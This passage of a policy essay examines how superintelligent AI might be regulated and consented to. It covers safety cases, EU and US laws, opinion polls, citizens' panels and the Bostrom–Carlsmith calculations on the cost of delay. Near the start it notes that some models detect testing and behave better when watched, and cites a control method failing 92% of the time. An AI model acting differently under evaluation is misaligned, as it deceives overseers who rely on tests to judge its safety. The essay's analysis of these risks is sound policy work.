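Deciding what evidence a company could offer before training is harder, since nobody can test a model that does not exist. A drug company needs FDA clearance before giving a new drug to its first volunteers, and the evidence at that point comes mostly from animal tests. An AI regulator could similarly approve training based on the company's security and its results with smaller models, then require tests of the finished model before staff used it widely and further tests before release. The early decisions would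 rest on weak evidence, but they would also expose fewer people.

Some models can tell when somebody is testing them, and may behave better then than they do in ordinary use.

Evaluators would also struggle to show through testing that a disaster was rare enough. If a model passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar trials. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion would take about three billion trials. Even that failure rate might be too high, because a million copies each making a thousand decisions a day would make a billion decisions daily. The trials also have to resemble the situations that matter, and nobody can stage a real opportunity to seize power to see what the model does.

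Reactor engineers also have too few disasters to estimate risk from directly, so they multiply the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. AI researchers have no comparable failure rates for components. Tegmark cites a calculation he made with students at MIT, in which a popular method of controlling a superintelligent system failed 92% of the time under their most optimistic assumptions. The figure depends on those assumptions, which nobody can check against a real superintelligent system.

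Regulators could approve AI models without a general numerical limit on risk, as the FDA does with drugs. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments a developer could use in a safety case for AI. The developer might argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. They added that developers might in future rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

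The easiest safety claim for a regulator to check is that a model is unable to cause serious harm. If a model repeatedly fails to plan an attack even with expert help, the regulator doesn't need to know its intentions. But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and developers then have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model can be trusted, which is much harder to test. An agency that started work today could approve many models on reasonable evidence, then find that developers could no longer provide it at about the time the models became most dangerous. If the burden of proof stayed on developers, the agency would then have to refuse approval.

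The regulator would also have considerable discretion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recognises the appeal of rules based on risk, which would reward a company for choosing a safer method even if it used ten times as much computing power. But it warns that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse such rules, because risk assessment is subjective. An administration could declare a critic's model too risky and a friend's model safe, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise. This is why Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process. Published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would help, though judges would also find the evidence hard to assess.

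### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in treating AI as a product. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows the structure of its safety rules for toys, lifts and machinery. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, a company must check it against the Act's requirements and declare that it complies. Most companies may do this check themselves. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

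Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents, but does not have to wait for approval. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can call for a dangerous model's withdrawal. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it does less about dangers inside the laboratory.

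The EU is also strengthening liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that the company was careless. A court may presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. But a company can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for systems whose behaviour surprises their developers. The directive also does not solve the problem of companies that cannot pay damages.

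American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

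New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed the ban.

Under these laws a developer mostly chooses its own safety standard, and the published standards have been weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found little independent oversight. Seven scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role similar to a chief risk officer in any detail. Several measured their risks against those of their competitors, so if every company lowered its standards together, each could still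 say it was no worse than the rest. California can now punish a company for breaking its promises, but not for promising too little. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Senate draft would go further and let the government block unsafe models. Stan reported in September that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court, and that the negotiators were still arguing over how much power to give the government and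 who should run the tests. The negotiators had not published a text.

The most divisive question has been *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. A company that sells one model nationwide has a fair complaint if each state tests it differently. But a weak federal law that overrode SB 53 would leave the country with less protection than it has now. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The House draft that Roll Call described the following June would have overridden state laws for three years. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework, and even then would let states regulate matters such as child safety.

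For now the federal government relies largely on the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress starting in January, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. One political scientist told Stanton he expected Trump to veto whatever they passed.

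### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually describes an agency that has come to serve the companies it is supposed to control, but Sacks's complaint is that a leading company is asking for rules that would hold back its rivals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic, although Karpf noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably to his September essay.

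Rules can favour large companies. If safety tests cost $20 million, they would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the smaller company unless it spent more than $1 billion on research, so this objection is weak for ordinary start-ups. It is stronger for a well-funded challenger just large enough to be covered. A limit on the pace of the whole industry could also protect the leader from being overtaken, though it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

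Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down, and was telling investors that it could sell into a market worth $30 trillion. He still wants the companies restrained, because he thinks a race between unregulated companies would produce the worst results, but he objects to Amodei deciding how to do it. Amodei answers that responsible companies can raise standards at other companies, because engineers prefer to work for them and competitors then copy their practices. He also admits that one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, even if the companies that lobby for them benefit.

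A regulator can also become too dependent on the companies it regulates after the law has passed. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work because they know the designs best. After the two 737 MAX crashes, a congressional investigation found that some of those employees had failed to pass on important concerns to the agency. Frontier AI has even fewer experts outside the companies, so an AI agency would probably have to hire or borrow the companies' staff.

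Private evaluators have a conflict of interest if the companies they judge also pay them. Anthropic's framework would have developers hire at least one qualified evaluator themselves. An evaluator that failed a model might then lose its customer to a more lenient rival. The government could instead choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on all developers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the pollution limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

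## What surveys, citizens' panels and votes say about consent to AI

Independent auditors can give a regulator better evidence about safety, but evidence about consent has to come from the public. That evidence ranges in weight from an answer to a pollster to an act of parliament.

A poll answer is the weakest kind. The person who gives it may have thought about the question for ten seconds, and nothing happens as a result. People who have spent several days questioning experts and arguing with each other give a better idea of what the public would accept if it understood the choice, but they have no authority to agree for anyone else. Voters do have that authority, though an election is evidence about AI only if AI was a prominent issue in it. A statute is stronger still, because elected representatives have to settle on exact words that will bind people who disagree. (The ranking is rough.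 Lobbyists sometimes win a law that most people dislike, and a lopsided poll is then the better guide to opinion.)

### The poll behind the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside its Statement, and supporters have since cited it as showing 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. The original report is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

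Respondents read a short description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description included scientific discoveries and an ability to outmanoeuvre human organisations, and ended with proponents' expectations of "enormous benefits" and critics' warnings of "extreme risks". Respondents' opinions on how such AI should be developed divided as follows.

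| Answer on superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| A middle position, which the firm classed as "ambiguous" | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | about 4% |

The 64% is the sum of the first two rows. Bryson Gillette fairly called these people "not bought in", but they were not agreeing with the Statement, because the answers did not mention a prohibition, a scientific consensus or public buy-in. Directly below the Statement's text, thezvi wrote that the institute's polling showed "64% agreement on this". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported that 64% thought superintelligence should wait until it was provably safe, which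 leaves out that nearly half of them wanted it never to be built.

The difference between the first two rows matters for the two grounds because making the technology safe might win over some of the 34%, but probably not the 30%. On a separate question, 64% also supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, which is closer to the Statement but again leaves out public buy-in. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, followed by government regulators, independent scientific organisations and then the AI companies. They seem to have wanted trustworthy experts in charge at least as much as they wanted a vote.

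### The other 95%

Max Tegmark said in Hardin's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That figure appears to count all respondents except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible".

That remainder includes the 16% in the middle, the few who gave no clear answer, and the 11% who were content with normal business processes. Many of that 11% would presumably accept a race, since companies normally compete. Tegmark's figure shows that very few Americans want superhuman AI at top speed, but it doesn't follow that the rest oppose a race. The better measure of opposition is 64%.

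The 5% may also understate support for the status quo. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the status quo as fast, unregulated development. But an American company that trains a model under ordinary commercial law could also be described as following normal business processes. If answers favoring normal business processes were counted too, support for the status quo would be 16%, still a small minority, outnumbered four to one.

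### How much depends on the question

In a survey of 2,000 people, chance moves a figure like 64% by about two points, but changing the options offered to respondents can move it much further.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a ban can depend on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between policies presented in pairs. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. Since the ban was the same in both pairs, its win mostly reflects dislike of having no rules. Similarly, 57% wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative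 included safeguards.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. It is easy to agree when a question names no drawback, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which is a reason to trust the forced choices more. In 2023, PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that YouGov had found, for the same institute, that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The difference between that figure and the later 21% does not show that opinion has softened, because the two questions described different proposals and offered different alternatives.

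Pollsters also recruit people differently. The AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels. Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses, so nearly every US adult has a chance of being selected. Pew has also repeated one question for years, which makes its trend more reliable than a comparison between pollsters. TechSpot reported that in 2026, 52% of US adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, half the 2021 share. However, the question is about daily life, and someone who dislikes their bank's chatbot may have no view about superintelligence.

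Americans also distinguish between uses of AI. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 53% approved of police using it to help identify suspects, while 27% approved of banks using it to screen loan applications. So people's general attitude toward AI, or their approval of one use, can't serve as consent to another use.

### A reported fall in concern

Campaigners have cited the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public opinion on AI, for the finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If this were right, the public would be growing more relaxed while developers were becoming more alarmed.

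The Seismic Foundation's own publications give little support for the claimed two-year drop to 36%. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. One round of interviews cannot show a two-year change unless someone had asked the same question earlier. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) does not list the drop among its key findings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), whose lead authors work at the foundation, reports that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. It also cites polls that suggest a decline in concern about AI harms, so the wider trend is unsettled, but the drop to 36% is too poorly supported to rely on.

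In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* put concern at 85%, including the 27% who were only "somewhat concerned". Counting only the "very" and "extremely" concerned gives 58%. A writer who used the first measure one year and the second the next could report a 27-point drop in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Outside the United States

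Most of these figures describe Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. HispanicAd's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) summarises a Pew survey of 25 countries from spring 2025, which found people more concerned than excited overall. In the median country, 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little, and 14% nothing at all. It is hard to say that this last group has agreed to AI or refused it.

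Enthusiasm for AI varies widely by region. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, notes that people in China and India are often more optimistic than people in Britain or the United States. Because these questions were about AI products in general, the answers don't show whether an optimistic respondent in Delhi would want a system that nobody could control. But the regional differences are a reason not to describe the 64% as the view of humanity.

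### Knowledge and salience

In the Bryson Gillette poll, better-informed people were more opposed to superhuman AI. The firm tested whether respondents knew which of 16 abilities AI already had. Among high scorers, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers.

The results do not establish that the public would turn further against superintelligence as it learned more. The abilities on the list included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, so people who already worried about these dangers were more likely to score well. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were also over-represented among those in favour.

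Most people also give AI a low priority, even if they answer firmly when pollsters ask about it. When Pew asked US voters to rate 16 issues before the midterm elections, AI came 11th, according to *美国中期选举*, a report by Huang (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, four at a time, and had them pick the most and least compelling each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. In March 2026, a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults also found that extinction moved people least, while environmental harms moved them most.

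A survey answer can be sincere even when the issue has low salience. Someone can firmly oppose a nuclear waste store in her county and still vote on taxes. But people who rarely think about an issue have not tested their opinion against the other side's arguments, and they could change their minds once companies began to campaign against a ban. Legislators also have little reason to act on such an opinion, which helps to explain how 64% of a public can be opposed while its government does nothing.

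### What people conclude after deliberating

In a Deliberative Poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a representative sample twice. Between the surveys, participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. The change in their answers suggests how the wider public's views would change if people had the same chance to learn about and discuss the issue.

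In October 2023 Meta, which develops AI models, ran a deliberative poll with James Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, met online to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, including where they should get their information and whether they should imitate people. The discussions made participants more positive about AI's impact. Majorities in each country accepted human-like chatbots, and chatbots that drew on a user's past conversations, as long as users were told.

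This differs from the Bryson Gillette poll, where respondents who knew more were more likely to be opposed. The most likely reason is that Meta's participants were judging a familiar product and were briefed on its uses. Meta also chose the subject and did not ask whether anyone should build something far more capable, so Lazar and Pascal's objection to company consultations applies here too.

In 2019 health researchers and Britain's data protection regulator held two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 people on each. Over five days, the jurors heard witnesses and compared accurate AI systems that could not explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for screening job applicants and deciding who should avoid prosecution. The jurors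 set different terms for different uses rather than accepting or rejecting AI as a whole, much as the Cambridge review board did for gene splicing.

Belgium held a national panel in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends to write joint recommendations on how Europe should handle AI. This kind of panel does not count members' opinions before and after, so it is better evidence of what conditions people can agree on than of how many changed their minds.

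None of these exercises asked whether superintelligence should be built, but they show that ordinary people can handle such a question in a few days. This weakens the argument that AI is too technical for the public to judge. A Deliberative Poll on superintelligence that used the answers in the table above would be cheap by the industry's standards, and would show whether the 34% who wanted safety first would still choose that answer after hearing from the 30% who wanted superintelligence never to exist.

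### The midterm elections of November 2026

The elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in America in which AI policy attracted large sums of money. Huang cited a Washington Post figure of more than $185 million from the big AI companies and their allies. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that two opposed groups, Public First and Leading the Future, spent over $50 million of their own through affiliated committees in nearly 50 races. Yet their television and online advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI.

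Many voters therefore saw advertisements funded by AI money but learned nothing about AI from them. Candidates who won with that help gained no mandate on AI, and neither did their opponents. Other groups did campaign openly on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over their AI records in four states, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together did the same to Republicans.

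Voters argued about data centres more than any other part of AI. Huang reported polls in which more than 40% of voters opposed new data centres anywhere in the country and more than 70% opposed one near their home. Republican candidates mostly supported construction with limited regulation, while Democrats tended to want stricter limits. Voters who choose a candidate because of their electricity bills do express an opinion about AI's costs, but not about whether a machine should outperform everyone at everything.

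The closest thing to a vote on superintelligence was the Senate race in Michigan. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban it and create a cabinet-level agency for AI, and Curi reported that he called AI the most important issue of the campaign. But he also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, and attacked his opponent for benefiting from Elon Musk's money. Voters could have supported him because they wanted the ban, disliked Musk, or always vote Democratic. The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress gives them the authority to legislate on AI, but it is even harder to infer from that result which AI policies voters wanted.

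The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so Americans could not have voted directly on superintelligence even if most had wanted to. No other country seems to have held such a vote either.

### What legislatures have agreed to

The best evidence that a public has consented to powerful AI comes from Europe. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46. Its preamble mentions the danger that developers might fail to keep general-purpose models under control, but the Act still allows companies to sell those models if they test them and reduce the risks. Parliament, an elected body, knew about the danger and accepted it on conditions. California's legislature did something similar with SB 53. So in at least these two places, the public has agreed to frontier AI through its elected representatives.

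Neither law authorises superintelligence. The legislators were regulating models that existed or that they could foresee, and both laws rely on developers to find out whether a much more capable model is dangerous.

A law can also go against what people want. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress passes its own law. If Congress overrode the states without regulating AI itself, it would be consenting for a public that mostly disagreed.

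### Not given, or refused?

There is strong evidence for the third premise of the argument from democratic consent, that no public has agreed to the development of superintelligence. No legislature has authorised it, no electorate has voted for it, and in the one detailed poll on the subject, 16% of Americans were willing to let it proceed at normal commercial speed or faster. The public's silence is not consent either, though a defender of the companies could argue that it is. People do not consent to things they have not considered, and a public that ranks AI 11th among its concerns has mostly not considered this question.

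The claim that the public has *refused* is much weaker. A refusal would need a vote or a law, as in Austria in 1978, and there has been neither. The polls support only the narrower claim that most Americans do not want superhuman AI under present conditions. For about half of the 64% who object, those conditions concern safety. If developers showed that a system was controllable and all of these people dropped their objection, opposition would fall to 30%, and the companies could well win a referendum.

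## Whose consent counts, and what it can justify, when AI affects everyone

Even if the companies won an American referendum on superintelligence, about 96% of the people affected by the result would have had no vote. It is hard to see how democratic consent could bind a farmer in Kenya whom nobody asked in the way it can bind a Texan who voted no.

In 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026) that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and that more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure. Americans had elected the government that ordered the test, but the Marshall Islanders, who lived under American administration, could not vote in American elections, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat caught in the fallout had no say.

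### Who should have a vote

Philosophers use the term *boundary problem* for the difficulty of deciding who should have a say in a democratic decision. Voting cannot solve it, because somebody would first have to choose the voters. Frederick Whelan, a political theorist quoted in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, concluded that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution".

In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), Valentini describes three principles that people have proposed instead. The *affinity principle* gives a vote to those who share a nation, society or culture, the *all-subjected principle* to everyone the resulting laws can coerce, and the *all-affected principle* to everyone whose interests the decision affects. For Castle Bravo, the affinity principle would probably have limited the vote to Americans. The all-subjected principle would have added the Marshall Islanders,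 and the all-affected principle would have added the Japanese fishermen as well.

The all-affected principle appeals to people because anyone without a say is likely to be subject to forces over which they have "little or no control" (Warren 2017, *The All Affected Interests Principle*). But it is hard to limit the vote to the people a project will actually affect. If Americans vote against building superintelligence, a Kenyan's life goes on as before and she had no claim to a vote, but if they vote in favour, she did have one, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until after the count. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, therefore extended the vote to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which gives nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

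*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't determine who should vote on what. This is a serious problem for local decisions, since someone in Peru would get a vote on a new library in Leeds. It matters much less for superintelligence, where the principle includes everyone for the ordinary reason that human extinction could kill them all.

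Supporters of the all-subjected principle think a state owes people a vote because it can tax and imprison them. An American law that let a company build superintelligence would not order a Kenyan woman to do anything, so the principle would not give her a vote. She could still have a right not to be harmed. A country may not poison a river it shares with a neighbour, even though the neighbour's citizens cannot vote in its elections. For most dangers that cross borders, it is reasonable for foreigners to rely on international law instead of a vote. This fails for extinction, because no court could award damages afterwards. It would also be odd if a government needed a woman's consent to fine her but not to risk her life.

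Valentini thinks neither of these principles suits every decision. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that who should have a say depends on why people value democracy. The Kenyan should be included if the purpose of democracy is to protect people's interests, because her life is at stake, but if its purpose is to justify the use of force, she has a weaker claim until somebody uses force against her.

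### What a world vote would look like

In the later *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for consent to advanced AI from "a solid majority of the world's population".

No procedure exists for holding a worldwide vote on AI. In the United Nations General Assembly, each country has one vote, so Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people count as much as India's 1.4 billion. A treaty ratified by countries with most of the world's population would come closer to worldwide consent, although some governments that signed it would be acting for people who cannot vote them out.

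Current institutions are much further from a world majority. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important international work on governing AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives fairness as one reason to include the others, but suggests that effectiveness may be the strongest reason, since dangerous work can move to any country left out. That is a good practical reason, but it justifies including only the countries where such work might go. A country too poor to host a large data centre could be left out, even though its people would share the danger.

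Erman and Furendal (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that good rules would not make up for leaving people out, and that judging AI governance only by its effects overlooks how people reach the decisions. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they also deny, like Abiri, that companies have the authority to fill the gap themselves.

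A more modest proposal is to let outsiders examine decisions without giving them a vote. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would leave the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, while protecting the "supervisory rights" of affected parties and subjecting major decisions to multilateral review. A Kenyan regulator could then ask to see an American safety case and publish its objections. This would be worthwhile and could begin long before anyone organised a world vote. But it could not count as consent, because affected parties could object to a decision without being able to refuse it.

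### People who do not exist yet

Future generations cannot vote in today's elections, just as a town's future residents cannot vote on its new housing. Arrhenius mentions in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that proxies could represent future generations. Wales already has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them.

A proxy could reasonably assume that future people would want humanity to survive long enough for them to be born, and would therefore accept very long delays to a technology. Bostrom argued in 2003 that such delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and all possible future people count. But the proxy would not necessarily support a permanent ban, because future people might also want the benefits of a safe superintelligence, including protection from other catastrophes.

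Deciding how many votes the proxy should have is harder. If it had one vote for each of the 10 million billion future people in Bostrom's conservative estimate, it would outvote everyone alive by more than a million to one. Elections would then be pointless, so any workable system has to limit the proxy's power to something like a few seats in an assembly or the right to delay a decision.

### What a majority may accept for others

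*Proximity Principle Adieu* points out that the all-affected and all-subjected principles concern only who has the right to vote, and that other principles must determine which matters a vote should settle.

If the whole world voted on a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and two-thirds were in favour, about 2.7 billion people would have refused. The expected number of deaths among them would be 27 million.

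Compared with residents who lose a vote on a speed limit, these people would face a far larger risk, might get no share of the benefits, and could not count on a second vote. Requiring a two-thirds majority makes the decision more representative but does not remove any of these differences.

A supporter of the system could reply that the objectors would benefit too, because it might cure their diseases and greatly lengthen their lives. But a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. Superintelligence differs from surgery because it would affect everyone or no one, so giving the objectors their way would deny its benefits to everyone who wanted them, including people who will soon die without them.

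### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He answers the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone now alive will die without it too. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics have.

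Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch went well, death rates would fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds, and people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching would therefore raise life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

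Bostrom does not present the 97% as a recommendation. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, and his later models allow for such caution. He also leaves out future generations, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still spreading it. He also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". That omission is strange because Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery, which normally requires the patient's consent.

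Even so, people would die during a pause, including some it was meant to protect. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In these models, the best choice is usually a short wait, often of months or a few years, after the system exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the real system.

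### A year's wait

Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, accepts that more people die if AI is delayed, but thinks Bostrom overstates how many. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die in each year of delay. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and another year of research would cut that risk to 19%. Assume also, as both of them do for simplicity, that a safe superintelligence would prevent almost all ordinary deaths.

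| | Launch now | Wait a year, 0.75% die | Wait a year, 2.5% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at launch | 8.00 billion | 7.94 billion | 7.80 billion |
| Chance the launch goes well | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Expected survivors | 6.40 billion | 6.43 billion | 6.32 billion |

At Carlsmith's rate, waiting saves about 31 million lives on average. At Bostrom's, it costs about 82 million. A quick way to see this is to compare the one percentage point gained in safety with the share of people who die during the year. One is more than 0.75 and less than 2.5. (The comparison is approximate, because some of the people who died while waiting would have died in a failed launch anyway.)

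For a delay of one year, Carlsmith's rate is clearly better. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.78% of the population. He gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, which assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying every year. Most people are unlikely to die next year, but their risk rises steeply as they age. The people alive now would grow older during a long pause, so the share of them dying each year would climb above 0.75%. Bostrom's rate is therefore too high for short delays but less misleading for delays of several decades.

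Both rates concern people alive now. For humanity's survival, the downside of a year's delay is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime. Carlsmith puts that chance at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point would outweigh a year of that risk by ten to one. He therefore expects that if future generations count for a great deal, several years of delay would be worthwhile, and perhaps many more.

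### Why a fixed standard of consensus can mislead

In these calculations, how long to wait depends mainly on how fast the risk is falling. If an AI system starts with a 20% risk and researchers halve it every year, the first year of waiting removes ten percentage points, the second removes five, and the fifth removes only about 0.6. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the yearly improvement is smaller than what is lost by waiting another year.

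| Yearly cost of waiting | Full years worth waiting | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, people alive now) | 3 | 2.5% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, people alive now) | 4 | 1.25% |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, survival of humanity) | 7 | 0.16% |

After four years, the remaining risk of 1.25% would still mean 100 million expected deaths. Few scientists would agree that such a system was safe, so a prohibition that lasted until they agreed would continue. But by then, each further year of delay would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented. For this reason, Carlsmith warns against very high fixed standards, such as formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus. A fixed standard can also end a pause too early. If scientists agreed that a 0.5% risk was safe enough while another month's work could halve it, ending the pause then would add 20 million expected deaths, far more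 than the roughly 5 million people who die in a month.

The case for a fixed standard is that nobody can measure these quantities. The people best placed to estimate how fast the risk is falling work for companies that want to launch, and they could announce that safety research had stalled whenever it suited them. A consensus requirement is harder to manipulate. It also partly reflects real uncertainty, because scientists who disagree widely about a risk probably don't know whether it is 1% or 20%.

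A better rule would require scientists to publish estimates of the risk and how fast it is falling at fixed intervals, and let the public or its representatives decide whether to keep waiting. Requiring public buy-in is more flexible than requiring a scientific consensus on safety, because voters can weigh the harms of delay. They may well be less willing to gamble than Bostrom's models imply. Häggström guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, it would be paternalistic to launch the system for their own good.

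### The people who cannot wait

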